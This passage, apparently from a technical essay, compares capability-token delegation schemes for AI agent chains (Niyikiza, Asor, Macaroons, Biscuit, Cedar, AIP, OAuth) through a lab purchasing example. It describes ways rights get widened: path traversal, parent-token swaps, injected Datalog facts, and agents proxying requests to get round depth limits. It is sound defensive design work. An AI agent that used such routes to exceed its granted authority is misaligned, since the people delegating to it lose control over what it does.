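| `all` | Values that meet every one of several constraints | Each parent clause has its own partner among the child's clauses, at least as narrow |
| `any` | Values that meet at least one of several constraints | Each child clause is at least as narrow as some parent clause |

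The two array types are easy to confuse. If an order carried lists of approvers and delivery rooms, `contains` could require that the approvers include the safety officer, and `subset` could limit delivery to two specific rooms.

A constraint of any type may replace a `wildcard`, and an `exact` value may replace a `range` or a `one_of` that includes it. The checker must reject every other pair of different types. Of the 81 ordered pairs of parent and child types, 19 can pass. The checker rejects a range from 100 to 100 as a child of `exact` 100, even though the two constraints mean the same thing.

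The rule for `all` takes the most work to check, because each parent clause must be paired with a different child clause that is no wider. Suppose the parent's clauses are "0 to 500" and "0 to 200", and the child's are "0 to 100" and "0 to 400". If a checker first pairs "0 to 500" with "0 to 100", it cannot pair the remaining two, because "0 to 400" is wider than "0 to 200". It has to go back and pair "0 to 500" with "0 to 400", and "0 to 200" with "0 to 100". A child with the single clause "0 to 100" fails, although that clause is narrower than both parent clauses, because it can be paired with only one of them.

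Two parts of the draft could mislead careful implementers. One is the rule on whether a limit includes its endpoint. If the parent permits amounts below 500 and the child permits amounts up to and including 200, the child is narrower. But the draft also requires that inclusivity only become more restrictive, and its example covers only equal limits. One programmer will accept this child and another may reject it, a disagreement that determinism should prevent.

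The other is the word "subsumes", which Niyikiza mostly uses to mean that a narrower constraint subsumes a wider one. This reverses the usual sense, but the rule for `any` follows the usual sense. The comparison function also takes the parent first in one passage and the child first in another. A programmer who mixes these up will build a checker that lets the holder of a 200-dollar token derive a 500-dollar one. One test with a wide child under a narrow parent would catch the mistake.

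### Open and closed worlds

T0 puts no constraints on search_catalogue. The draft treats such a tool as *open-world*, meaning the holder may call it with any arguments. Even one constraint makes a tool *closed-world*, meaning an invocation must include every argument the token lists and no others. T0 lists "product: anything" because the enforcement point would otherwise refuse every order that specifies a product.

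Closed-world tools have no optional arguments. Suppose a customer can choose whether to add a delivery day to an order. T0 cannot allow both choices, because every order must include a delivery day if T0 names that argument, and no order may include one if T0 does not.

Under this rule, a child token must keep exactly the argument names of its parent. Suppose the coordinator wants Friday deliveries and adds "delivery_day: Friday" to T1. The new token permits only orders with exactly four arguments, while T0 permits only orders with exactly three, so no order satisfies both. In most policy languages, an extra condition would narrow the permission instead. Dropping "amount" from T1 causes the same problem, because the new token permits only orders with exactly two arguments.

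A child token may introduce names only for an open-world tool. If the coordinator limited T2 to searches with the query "gloves", neither T2 nor any token derived from it would permit a search that includes a page number.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), the draft that defines the Agent Delegation Chain, makes the opposite choice and treats a missing constraint as no limit. A child may add constraints but may not drop any, so the coordinator could add the Friday condition. However, this rule can permit too much when a tool changes. If the ordering service introduced an optional "tip" argument, the buying agent could add a 1,000-dollar tip to a 200-dollar order, because nobody had thought to limit tips. Under Niyikiza's rule, the enforcement point would refuse any order with a tip until the manager issued a new root token. For a tool that spends money,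 Niyikiza's closed rule seems the better default, though it means reissuing tokens whenever agents need a new argument.

### Six children of T0

The table shows how the draft's rules apply to six tokens that the coordinator might derive for the buying agent. None of the tokens restricts the product.

| Constraints on place_order | Narrower than T0 in meaning? | Checker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A or B; `range` 0 to 200 (this is T1) | Yes | Accept |
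| A or B; `range` with only an upper limit of 200 | No, it permits negative amounts | Reject |
| A or D; `range` 0 to 200 | No, it permits orders from D | Reject |
| A or B; `exact` 100 | Yes | Accept |
| A or B; `one_of` 100, 200 | Yes | Reject |
| T1 plus "delivery_day: Friday" | No, the sets are disjoint | Reject |

The token that names supplier D is useless even for orders from supplier A, because the enforcement point rejects the whole chain before it checks the order. Asor has the deriving software prevent this by building the child as the *meet* of the parent and the request, which is the widest token that is narrower than both. A request for A and D would then produce a token for A alone. This lets the work continue, but the coordinator may not notice that it received less than it asked for, whereas a rejection would reveal the mistake.

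The checker rejects only one harmless child, the list of 100 and 200. Both amounts lie between 0 and 500, and the checker would accept either alone as an `exact` value. It rejects the list because the permitted pairs do not include `one_of` under `range`.

### What incompleteness costs

There are three ways around this rejection. The coordinator can derive two tokens, one for each amount. It can instead grant the range from 100 to 200, which also permits an order for 137 dollars. Or the manager can plan ahead and write the amount in T0 as an `any` constraint whose only clause is the range from 0 to 500. The child may then use `any` with the clauses `exact` 100 and `exact` 200, because the checker compares clause by clause and accepts an `exact` value under a range, but every child of T0 must then also use `any` for the amount. The second way is the easiest, which is worrying because it means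 that a checker that rejects precise tokens encourages people to issue wider ones.

Niyikiza deliberately limits the core set to types with simple rules that every implementation can follow identically. Each additional pair adds code to every enforcement point, and a mistake in that code could amplify rights, whereas a missing pair only causes a refusal.

This reasoning is stronger for some pairs than for others. A child might permit "any supplier except C" under a parent that permits "A, B or C". If the ordering service knows only those three suppliers, the child means "A or B" and is narrower. If supplier D joins next week, the child also permits D, which the parent does not. Niyikiza sensibly rejects this pair because a checker would need to know which suppliers exist. For a list of numbers under a range, the checker would only have to test each number against the two limits, so leaving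 that pair out saves very little work.

An enforcement point receives the whole chain, so it could also test each request against every token and permit only what all of them permit, without comparing their texts. The buying agent's effective rights would be C(T0) ∩ C(T1), which cannot exceed C(T0) whatever the coordinator writes. The list of 100 and 200 would work, and a child that named A and D would work only for A. Macaroons and Biscuits use a similar method, in which each holder adds conditions and the service evaluates all of them when a request arrives.

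Comparing texts lets the buying agent check the chain as soon as it receives T1, before any request arrives, and then read what it may do from T1 alone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise enforces the subset relation at delegation, and its policies cannot express a widening. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, also prefer limits signed into a credential to rules evaluated on each call, because a misconfigured policy can silently widen an agent's rights. That objection is fair for policies that an administrator keeps on a server, but it has little force against the intersection of signed tokens, which no administrator can edit.

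### More expressive languages

Nine types cannot express every rule a laboratory might want, such as "orders above 100 dollars only from suppliers that the safety officer has approved". General policy languages can express such rules, and deciding a single request in them is easy, but comparing two policies is harder. To decide a request, a program inserts the request's values into the policy and calculates the result. To compare two policies, it has to reach a conclusion about every possible request, and 30 yes-or-no attributes give 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. Good methods avoid trying them all, but no known method takes only polynomial time on every pair of policies.

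Biscuit's policies are based on Datalog, a language of rules such as "X may order if Y approved X and Y is an officer". Checking a request against a set of Datalog rules always terminates. But if the rules may be recursive, no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether one permits only what the other permits. A token format that needs such comparisons must restrict its rules or use an incomplete check. Biscuit does not need them, because it narrows a token only by adding conditions.

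Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), was designed so that programs can compare policies. A Cedar policy set consists of permit and forbid rules, and it allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Vatsa and colleagues write sem(*P*) for the set of requests that a policy set *P* permits, which plays the part of C(*T*). Cedar's tools translate the question "is sem(*P*₁) inside sem(*P*₂)?" into a search for a counterexample, a request that *P*₁ permits and *P*₂ does not. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, carries out the search. For the child with amounts 100 and 200, the formula is

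(amount = 100 ∨ amount = 200) ∧ ¬(0 ≤ amount ≤ 500)

No amount satisfies it, so the child is narrower and the check succeeds where Niyikiza's fails. For the child that names supplier D, the solver finds an order from D, so the coordinator can see exactly what is wrong.

The method is sound and complete only because Cedar's designers left many features out of the language. *Cedar* (2024) describes its translation as the first for a non-trivial policy language to be decidable, sound and complete. One difficulty was that Cedar policies can refer to members of a group, and groups can contain other groups. Without a rule against cycles, a solver may consider a case in which group A is inside group B and B is inside A, then return a counterexample that could never occur. But a general rule covering all possible groups can make the solver run out of time or return "unknown". Cedar's translation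 therefore states the rule only for the terms that appear in the policies, which is enough to exclude these false counterexamples.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves the translation correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and writing the proofs exposed subtle errors during development. On a set of example applications, a query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. That could be fast enough for an enforcement point checking an order of laboratory supplies, though perhaps not for one checking thousands of searches a second. The laboratory would also have to trust the solver, which the proofs do not cover.

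People are poor at making these comparisons by eye. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing policy that lets owners see all their photos and everyone see public image files. A developer splits it into three tidier rules, one of which forbids access to private files. The new version looks equivalent, but Cedar Analysis reports that it permits less, because owners can no longer open their own private photos.

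Language models make such mistakes too, which matters if an agent writes the policy for its helper. Vatsa and colleagues had a model write Cedar policies for 200 cases in which the correct policy was known. When the model wrote the policies directly, 132 were equivalent to the correct ones. The number rose to 178 when their system had the model build each policy from small reviewed pieces and gave it the checker's counterexamples.

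Their system tests each policy against *ceilings*, which limit what the policy may permit, and *floors*, which are requests it must permit. The relation ⊑ checks only a ceiling, which for T1 is the parent token. A token that permits nothing would pass that check, but the buying agent could do no work with it. A coordinator could add a floor, such as a 150-dollar order from supplier A, and test T1 against it before sending the token.

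Niyikiza allows Cedar as an extension type if its registration defines both a way to decide requests and a comparison procedure. A complete procedure would satisfy the determinism requirement in principle. In practice, a solver needs a time limit, so a comparison that finishes on a fast machine may time out on a slow one. The registration would have to handle that case, for instance by limiting the size of the policies.

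### An order with very little to compare

At the other extreme, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, use an order that any programmer could implement in five lines. Each token covers one action on one resource. A child token is narrower when

*a′* = *a*,  *r′* = *r*,  *b′* ≤ *b*,  *e′* ≤ *e*,  *d′* < *d*

where *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. The action and resource stay fixed, the number of calls and the lifetime may shrink or stay equal, and the depth must fall. No token is narrower than itself under this definition, so the symbol ⊑ does not have the same meaning here as in Niyikiza's draft. A reader who compares the two should not carry theorems from one to the other.

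This order is simple because it cannot express T1. The manager would have to issue separate tokens for searching and ordering. The coordinator could pass on the ordering token with fewer calls or an earlier expiry, but could not remove supplier C or reduce 500 dollars to 200, except perhaps through an optional "behavioral bound" that the order does not compare.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao can accept this because their agents use short-lived tokens. A policy engine issues a token for each proposed call, after checking where sensitive arguments such as a payee's name came from. In their banking example, the token lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The engine makes the detailed decision when it issues the token, so the agent must be able to reach the engine. Under Niyikiza's draft, by contrast, the coordinator can derive T1 offline.

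### When the same text leads to different actions

All these orders compare invocations, which are only text until a tool acts on them. Niyikiza leaves it to the tool's contract to determine which resource an argument affects. A child token can therefore be narrower by every rule and still reach a resource that the manager never meant to grant.

**Paths and web addresses.** Suppose a token lets an agent read files whose path begins with /catalogue/. The path /catalogue/../billing/accounts.txt passes a test on the raw text, but ".." means "go up one level", so the tool opens a billing file. Niyikiza's sample extension for paths resolves such parts first and then compares whole segments, so /data does not cover /database. In Asor's draft, the operation pattern crm.* likewise covers crm.read but not crmx.read. But the draft's `prefix` constraint compares plain strings, so a prefix of https://supplier-a.example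 would also match https://supplier-a.example.attacker.net. Even a careful check fails if the tool interprets the text differently from the checker, for instance by decoding "%2e%2e" into ".." after the check.

The values 200, 200.0 and "200" may or may not be the same amount. Niyikiza has both sides convert arguments to a standard form before comparing them, which makes 1.0 equal to 1. A `range` accepts only numbers, so the text "200" fails. Units are harder to handle, because if orders had a currency argument and T1 left it unrestricted, the buying agent could spend 200 pounds instead of 200 dollars. A token that repeats a name, for example by giving its upper limit as 200 and then as 2,000, has no single meaning, since some programs keep the first value and others the last. Asor requires verifiers to reject such tokens.

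Both drafts require an enforcement point to refuse a request if the token contains a type of constraint it doesn't recognize. Suppose a newer version of the format adds a `weekday` constraint. An older enforcement point that skipped it would permit orders that the issuer meant to forbid. Nobody can therefore rely on a new type until the enforcement points support it. Niyikiza, however, requires enforcement points to ignore unknown fields outside the part of the token that holds the constraints. If the manager wrote the 500-dollar total outside that part of T0, as a field called "max_total", a compliant enforcement point would accept the token and never apply the limit.

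**Tools that change after the grant.** T1 identifies its tool only by the name "place_order". Suppose the ordering service redefines "amount" at noon, from the total price to the price per item. C(T1) still contains the same invocations, but an order for ten items at 200 each now costs 2,000 dollars. The 15-dollar delivery charge raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because an order with amount 190 belongs to C(T1) whatever the final bill is. Niyikiza advises the root issuer to verify that tool names are meaningful before signing, but the issuer makes that check only once.

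A specification can reduce this risk by requiring each tool's name to include a version number or a cryptographic fingerprint of the tool's description. The draft compares tool names character by character, so a token for the old name would not work for the changed tool, and the manager would have to look at the new description before granting access again. A fingerprint does not protect against a service that changes its code but not its description.

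## Passing rights from agent to agent without widening them

When the coordinator derives T1 from T0, T1 must grant no more than T0. A specification can assure the ordering service of this in two ways. Under *accumulation*, each holder adds conditions to the token it received, and a request must meet every condition in the chain. Under *comparison*, each holder writes a new token that states its whole scope, and the enforcement point checks each token against its parent.

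Accumulation needs no test of whether one token is narrower than another. If a holder adds the condition *c* to a token *T*, then

C(*T* with *c*) = C(*T*) ∩ {invocations that meet *c*} ⊆ C(*T*)

whatever *c* happens to be. A badly written condition may make the token useless, but it can't widen it. Under comparison, the guarantee depends on a sound procedure for comparing scopes, and some designs don't supply one. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) has each service check that the grants in a chain only narrow, but a footnote leaves the method to each domain.

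*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* uses both. It makes a subset check at each delegation and defines an agent's effective rights as the intersection of all the sets along the chain, minus any expired rights. The intersection is the same as the last set if the subset check works, and it still keeps the agent within the root's rights if the check has a bug.

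### A chain of keyed hashes

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known form of accumulation. A *macaroon* is a bearer token, like a browser cookie, with attached conditions called *caveats*. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Only someone with the key can compute the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the key.

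The service that will receive the requests creates the macaroon, because only that service knows the root key. The manager would therefore ask the ordering service to create T0 instead of signing it alone. The service picks a secret root key *K* and a public identifier *id* from which it can find *K* again. T0 needs two caveats:

- *c*₁: the tool is search_catalogue, or it is place_order with supplier A, B or C and an amount from 0 to 500
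- *c*₂: the time is before 18:00

The service then hashes the identifier and the caveats in order, using each result as the key for the next step:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, c1)
s2 = HMAC(s1, c2)
```

T0 consists of *id*, the two caveats and its signature, *s*₂. The service keeps *K* secret and leaves *s*₀ and *s*₁ out of the token.

The coordinator can make T1 offline. It adds *c*₃ (the tool is place_order, the supplier is A or B, and the amount is at most 200) and *c*₄ (the time is before 15:00). It then computes *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, *c*₃) and *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, *c*₄), and gives the buying agent *id*, all four caveats and *s*₄.

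The buying agent can add a fifth caveat, because *s*₄ is the key for the next step. It cannot remove *c*₄, because a token ending at *c*₃ needs the signature *s*₃, and the agent cannot recover that key from the output *s*₄. It also cannot change an earlier caveat, because that would alter every later value in the chain, and the agent lacks the keys to recompute them. The coordinator can still use T0, because deriving a narrower token does not cancel the broader one. Asor lists this among the security considerations for delegation chains generally.

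When an order arrives, the ordering service finds *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the last value with *s*₄. It then evaluates all four caveats, so children that Niyikiza's checker rejects become usable. For instance, a caveat of only "at most 200" does not allow negative amounts, because *c*₁ still applies.

However, caveats restrict only what they mention, so a new "tip" argument would again escape every limit in T1. Birgisson and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a read-only storage service adds a delete operation after people hold macaroons that never mention operations. They suggest that the service refuse delete requests made with old macaroons, or that every macaroon include a caveat naming the version of the service it was made for.

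### Conditions that somebody else must confirm

A *third-party caveat* requires confirmation from a party other than the service that receives the request. Suppose the coordinator wants the laboratory's safety office to confirm that a product is not hazardous before the buying agent orders it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The coordinator picks a fresh random key *k* and sends it to the safety office with the condition. The office returns an identifier, *cid*, from which only the office can recover both.
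2. The coordinator encrypts *k* under T1's current signature, *s*₄, to get *vid*. It adds the pair (*vid*, *cid*) to T1 as a caveat and computes a new signature, *s*₅, from *s*₄ and the pair.
3. Before ordering gloves, the buying agent sends *cid* to the office. The office checks the product and returns a *discharge macaroon*, whose own chain of hashes starts from *k*. The office can add caveats to it, such as "the product is gloves" and "within the next five minutes".
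4. The buying agent binds the discharge to T1, for example by hashing the two signatures together, and sends both with the order.
5. The ordering service recomputes T1's chain, which gives it *s*₄. It uses *s*₄ to decrypt *vid*, obtains *k* and checks the discharge.

The ordering service needs no relationship with the safety office and does not learn what condition the office checked. The binding in step 4 protects an agent that contacts a fraudulent service by mistake. Without the binding, that service could reuse the discharge to satisfy the same caveat in a macaroon of its own.

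Birgisson and colleagues report that Adriana López-Alt proved three macaroon constructions secure. The proofs also showed that the encryption in caveat identifiers must detect tampering as well as hide the contents, a requirement that an implementer could easily miss.

### Why the verifier can also forge

A verifier checks a macaroon by recomputing its chain from *K*, so it can also compute *s*₀ and forge a macaroon with no caveats. This is harmless while only the ordering service checks tokens, because it already controls the purchasing account. If suppliers A, B and C checked tokens themselves, each would need *K* and could use it to place orders with itself on the laboratory's account.

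Birgisson and colleagues write that macaroons have no real advantage over public-key schemes such as SPKI except efficiency and ease of adoption. The difference in speed was large at the time. On their server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458 microseconds. Their public-key variant also needs a new RSA key pair at every delegation, which took 54 milliseconds to make.

That argument is now much weaker for agents. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) measured about half a millisecond for a delegation step with the newer Ed25519 signatures, while the system's two language-model calls took a total of 2.7 seconds.

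### Public keys and scoped facts

Biscuit, an Eclipse project since 2025, also accumulates restrictions in the token, but uses public-key signatures instead of a shared secret. A token is a series of blocks. The first, the *authority block*, grants rights, and according to the Biscuit specification each later block contains checks that reduce them.

According to the Biscuit library's documentation, blocks are linked because each signature covers the block's content and the public key for the next block. In the laboratory, the manager signs the authority block together with a new public key and gives the coordinator the matching private key. The coordinator uses it to sign a second block, along with another new public key. It then passes both blocks and the newest private key to the buying agent but keeps the older private key. The buying agent can add a third block, but to remove the second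 it would need the private key that the coordinator kept. Anyone with the manager's public key can verify the whole token but cannot forge one.

Biscuit's blocks contain facts and rules in Datalog as well as checks, which creates a risk that simple caveats do not have. Suppose the part of T0 that governs orders reads:

```
approved("A");  approved("B");  approved("C");
check if supplier($s), approved($s);
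```

When an order for supplier D arrives, the enforcement point supplies the fact supplier("D"), and the manager's check fails. But if all blocks shared one pool of facts, the buying agent could add a block containing approved("D"), which would make the check succeed and widen the agent's rights while leaving every signature valid.

The remedy is to limit which facts a check can use. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial* (2021) explains an early version, in which only the first block or the verifier could mark a fact with #authority. Daniel Vaughan's *Biscuit Tokens for Agent Identity* (2026) summarises the current version, in which the rules in a block use only facts from the authority block, the same block and the enforcement point. The manager's check therefore cannot use approved("D").

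A specification must therefore state two premises to prove that adding to a token never widens it. The first is that holders cannot remove earlier conditions, which the cryptography ensures. The second is that nothing a holder adds can turn an earlier condition from false to true, which the scoping rule ensures.

Biscuit's "trusting" keyword allows exceptions to the scoping rule by letting a check accept facts from a block signed by the owner of a named public key. The Biscuit library treats the block's contents as coming from that owner. The safety office could sign a block saying that gloves are safe, much as it issued a discharge macaroon. The exception is safe as long as the manager chose the key. An enforcement point whose own policy accepted facts from every block would let any holder grant itself rights.

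### Chains in which every token restates its scope

Niyikiza's draft uses comparison. It has six rules for a valid chain, numbered I1 to I6. Rule I4 compares the constraints, and I6 makes the presenter prove control of a key when it uses the token. The other four link each child to its parent:

- I1, delegation authority: the key that signs the child must be the holder's key named in the parent, and the child's issuer field must contain that key's fingerprint.
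- I2, depth: the child's depth is its parent's plus one, and it may not exceed the limit in either token. A child may lower the limit but not raise it.
- I3, lifetime: the child may not expire later than its parent or have an earlier issue time.
- I5, parent hash: the child contains a SHA-256 fingerprint of the exact text that its parent's issuer signed.

The table shows T0 and T1 in this format, with a depth limit that the manager and the coordinator might choose.

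| Field | T0 | T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Manager's | Coordinator's |
| Issuer | Manager's address | Fingerprint of the coordinator's key |
| Holder's key | Coordinator's | Buying agent's |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 15:00 |
| Depth | 0 | 1 |
| Depth limit | 2 | 1 |
| Parent hash | None | Fingerprint of T0 |
| Orders | A, B or C; 0 to 500 | A or B; 0 to 200 |
| Searches | Any | None |

The ordering service verifies T0 with the manager's public key, which it already has, and T1 with the coordinator's public key, which it finds in T0. It applies the rules to the pair and then tests the order against T1 alone, so containment depends heavily on I4. Niyikiza warns that an enforcement point that skips this rule or gets it wrong provides no containment, whereas under accumulation the manager's original conditions would still apply to the order.

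Restating everything also makes tokens larger. Niyikiza puts a single token at 1 to 4 kilobytes, so a chain of two or more will often exceed the 4 to 8 kilobytes that common web servers accept in a request header. The draft recommends sending the chain in the request body.

### A child attached to the wrong parent

Even though T1 already has a valid signature from T0's holder, the parent hash matters when one key holds several tokens. Suppose the coordinator also works for a second laboratory, whose manager has given the coordinator a token U0 with the same constraints, expiry and depth limit as T0. Both tokens name the same coordinator key. The coordinator derives T1 from T0, and the buying agent, which has a copy of U0 from an earlier job, presents the chain (U0, T1).

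Without I5, this chain passes. The coordinator's key in U0 matches the signature on T1, the depth is right, T1 expires before U0, and its constraints are narrower than U0's. The buying agent can't place any new kind of order, but the second laboratory now pays for the gloves. If the first manager revokes T0, T1 still works under U0. With I5, the ordering service compares the fingerprint in T1 with U0's fingerprint, finds that they differ and refuses the order.

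Asor, who uses the same kind of hash, points to a worse case in which the substitute parent is broader. Suppose the coordinator mistakenly derives an 800-dollar token from T0. The ordering service would reject it under T0, but if U0 permits 1,000 dollars, a presenter could make the token valid by replacing T0 with U0 as its parent.

Using a different key for every token would also prevent the swap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao bind each token to one session, so agents in an unrelated session cannot reuse it. Macaroons need no extra rule, because T1's chain of hashes begins with T0's identifier.

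### UCAN, AIP and OAuth Token Exchange

UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) is another public-key scheme in which holders can narrow their tokens. According to Prakash, it nests signed tokens inside one another, so their total size grows with the square of the nesting depth, and it names rights with flat labels such as "msg/send". T1's 200-dollar limit would not fit in such a label. Prakash is proposing an alternative to UCAN, so the comparison is not neutral.

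That alternative is the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026. Its *Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens* come in a compact form for a single step and a chained form built on Biscuit. The authority block sets the rights, a budget ceiling for the token, an expiry time and a maximum delegation depth. Each delegation block names the agents delegating and receiving the rights and must state a purpose. A final block can record the result and cost of the work, though by default the agent reports these itself.

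Prakash's measurements suggest that long chains add little overhead. In the Python version, a chained token grew from 444 bytes with no delegation to 2,196 bytes with five, and the time to verify it rose from 0.11 to 0.45 milliseconds. The Rust version was slower, at 0.75 milliseconds for five delegations, which Prakash attributes to more thorough evaluation of the Datalog. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 0.086 per cent of the total time.

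The security results need more caution. AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. They missed the other two, delegating too deeply and leaving the purpose blank, because they have no rules about depth or purpose. The test therefore shows that AIP enforces its own rules, but it gives little evidence about attacks that Prakash did not think of.

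The paper also describes a block that widens its scope as failing "cryptographic verification". But a signature can only establish who wrote a block, and a block that claims 800 dollars can have a valid signature. Evaluating the earlier blocks' checks stops the widening. An implementer who took the phrase literally might verify only the signatures.

In OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), an authorization server issues the new token instead of the holder deriving it. The coordinator would send T0 to the server and ask for a narrower token for the buying agent. The server decides what to grant, and a nested field called "act" can record who acted before. Asor explains that a service receiving the token considers only its top-level claims and the current actor, and that the rest of the record is history for auditors. If the server mistakenly issued a token for 5,000 dollars, the ordering service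 could not detect the mistake even from a complete list of earlier actors.

The server must then be trusted and reachable for every delegation, but it observes each one as it happens. Asor treats offline-verifiable chains and delegation through a server as two halves of one design, since a parent hash lets an offline verifier reconstruct what a server would have observed directly.

### Limits on delegation depth

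The depth limit of 1 in T1 stops the buying agent from deriving a token for a helper. Most designs for agents include such a limit. Prakash's default is 3. The example policy from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also sets a maximum of 3, and it requires a separate rule allowing each type of agent to delegate to the next. Asor recommends a low value, such as 5.

These limits are not all counted the same way. Niyikiza's and Asor's drafts both use a field called del_max_depth and ask for it to be registered as a standard name. In Niyikiza's draft, a value of 3 permits three derivations after the root. In Asor's, the value is the maximum number of tokens in the chain, including the root, so 3 permits only two derivations. A root token with the value 1 could therefore have a child under Niyikiza's draft but not under Asor's. Asor's verification steps also compare the length of the chain only with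 the root's limit, so an enforcement point that followed them would ignore a lower limit set by the coordinator in T1.

Niyikiza gives two reasons for limiting the length of a delegation chain. Very long chains could exhaust an enforcement point's memory or time. Each derivation also adds an agent whose judgment the enforcement point has to trust, because a compromised agent can narrow a token in an attacker's favour, for example by restricting a helper to supplier B, which is paying the attacker. Zou and colleagues also list unbounded chains as a threat because they create "laundering paths for authority".

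In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Alan Karp, who has worked on capability security for decades, objects to depth limits, restrictions on who may receive a right, and SPKI's do-not-delegate flag, because each relies on the issuer knowing how the holder organises its work. A depth limit of 3, for example, may suit everyone until one company adds a security step that needs its own token.

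Karp's main example is a holder at the maximum delegation depth that may both query and update a database. The holder wants to run a query with a program it does not fully trust, but the depth limit prevents it from deriving a query-only token. It may well hand over its own credential instead, and the program can then update the database in the holder's name. If something goes wrong, the records no longer show who did it. A holder that cannot share its credential can still act as a proxy and send the program's requests as its own.

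The evidence for how often this happens comes from Karp's consulting experience, mostly with people, and software agents may behave differently. An agent whose private key is in protected storage cannot give the key away. It can still act as a proxy, and no token format can prevent that, because the enforcement point receives an ordinary request with a valid signature. Suppose the buying agent's helper needs only to place orders of up to 50 dollars with supplier A. A derived token would limit it to those orders. If the buying agent instead forwards whatever the helper requests, the helper can spend 200 dollars at a time with A or B.

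This weakens the second reason for a limit, because the limit reduces how many agents sign tokens but not how many influence an order. The first reason is sound, but limiting the chain's size achieves much of the same effect. Niyikiza recommends a maximum of 256 kilobytes for a chain, which allows 64 to 256 tokens at 1 to 4 kilobytes each.

The two sides disagree less than Karp's title suggests. Niyikiza thanks Karp for discussing delegation depth, and the draft warns that a tight limit on depth can lead holders to reuse broader tokens. It advises issuers to leave room in the limit for handovers and helpers.

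The documentation for Biscuit's Haskell library describes a stricter option, in which a holder seals a token so that nobody can add another block. For a bearer token, this seems to restrict the wrong thing, because sealing stops the next holder from narrowing the token but doesn't stop anyone from copying it.

### What a depth limit makes provable

A limit of *D*, counted in Niyikiza's way, implies that no accepted chain contains more than *D* derivations, so the enforcement point verifies at most *D* + 1 token signatures. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao get a similar bound by making the remaining depth fall at every step. A depth limit does not bound the number of agents, because a holder may derive any number of children at the same depth. With a limit of 1, the coordinator could still create a thousand buying agents.

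The main guarantee is that the last token in a chain grants no rights beyond those of the root. This holds without a limit on the chain's length, because inclusion is transitive.

A third theorem concerns responsibility. For every accepted order, the holder of the last token signed the request, and each earlier holder signed the delegation to the next. This establishes only which keys were used. Proving which agent placed the order also requires the assumption that agents do not share keys or forward one another's requests. If Karp is right, a tight depth limit makes that assumption less likely to hold, so the laboratory's audit log would become less useful in exchange for a theorem about chain length.

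Karp proposes replacing the prohibition with a request, either "Please do not delegate" or a request to delegate only under a stated policy. A holder who departs from the request gives a reason, and the issuer can later review the exceptions to improve the policy. In the table of moves, the invoke move would permit the helper's order and add a mark to the log. AIP's required statement of purpose could hold the reason. However, an enforcement point can check only that the field is not empty, and a language model can always write something plausible, so the mark is useful only if a person reads it.

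The better choice for the laboratory seems to be a generous hard limit to protect the ordering service, with an advisory limit in T1. A strict limit is less of a drawback in a system like AgentCap, where an agent can request a new token from the policy engine for each call and so has less reason to borrow another agent's.

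## Deciding a request as a logical proof

An enforcement point can also treat each token as a signed statement. This gives a second way to define decide, the function from states and requests to answers. Here decide returns "permit" exactly when the statements together prove that the request should go ahead, instead of checking a list of conditions.

### "Says" and "speaks for"

In 1993, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, set out a vocabulary that later work still uses. It has three main forms:

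- *A* says *s*: the principal *A* stands behind the statement *s*, which may be a claim or a request such as "place this order".
- *A* speaks for *B*: whatever *A* says, *B* says too.
- *A* controls *s*: if *A* says *s*, then *s* holds. An access-control list for *s* is a list of the principals that control it.

Delegation needs one more rule, called *handoff*. If *A* says that *B* speaks for *A*, the service concludes that *B* speaks for *A*. Abadi and colleagues decline to make handoff a general law, because a principal can be a group. If every member of a purchasing committee speaks for it and the committee can use handoff, any member can add new members. A specification therefore has to list the principals whose handoffs the service accepts.

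Plain "speaks for" also grants too much authority. If T0 meant "the coordinator speaks for the manager", the coordinator could order from supplier D or sign new root tokens. Abadi and colleagues limit a delegation with *roles*. The manager delegates only as "manager in the role of glove buyer", and every service that should accept requests from this weaker principal adds it to its access-control list. To grant the buying agent anything narrower, the coordinator would need another new role and another change to the ordering service's list.

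Howell and Kotz (2000), in *A Formal Semantics for SPKI*, remove that burden by attaching a set of statements to the delegation, so the access-control lists stay as they are. "*B* speaks for *A* on *T*" means that if *B* says *s*, and *s* is in the set *T*, then *A* says *s*.

### The buying agent's order, line by line

Let *r* be the statement "place an order with supplier A for 150 dollars' worth of gloves at 11:00". Howell and Kotz put the time of an action into the statement, so expiry needs no separate rule. Let *P*₀ be the set of requests that T0 permits, all timed before 18:00, and *P*₁ the set that T1 permits, all timed before 15:00. The service accepts handoffs from the manager and the coordinator.

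| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager controls *r* | The ordering service's own rule |
| 2 | Manager says (coordinator speaks for manager on *P*₀) | Signature on T0 |
| 3 | Coordinator says (buying agent speaks for coordinator on *P*₁) | Signature on T1 |
| 4 | Buying agent says *r* | Signature on the request |
| 5 | Coordinator speaks for manager on *P*₀ | Line 2 and the manager's handoff |
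| 6 | Buying agent speaks for coordinator on *P*₁ | Line 3 and the coordinator's handoff |
| 7 | Coordinator says *r* | Lines 4 and 6; *r* is in *P*₁ |
| 8 | Manager says *r* | Lines 5 and 7; *r* is in *P*₀ |
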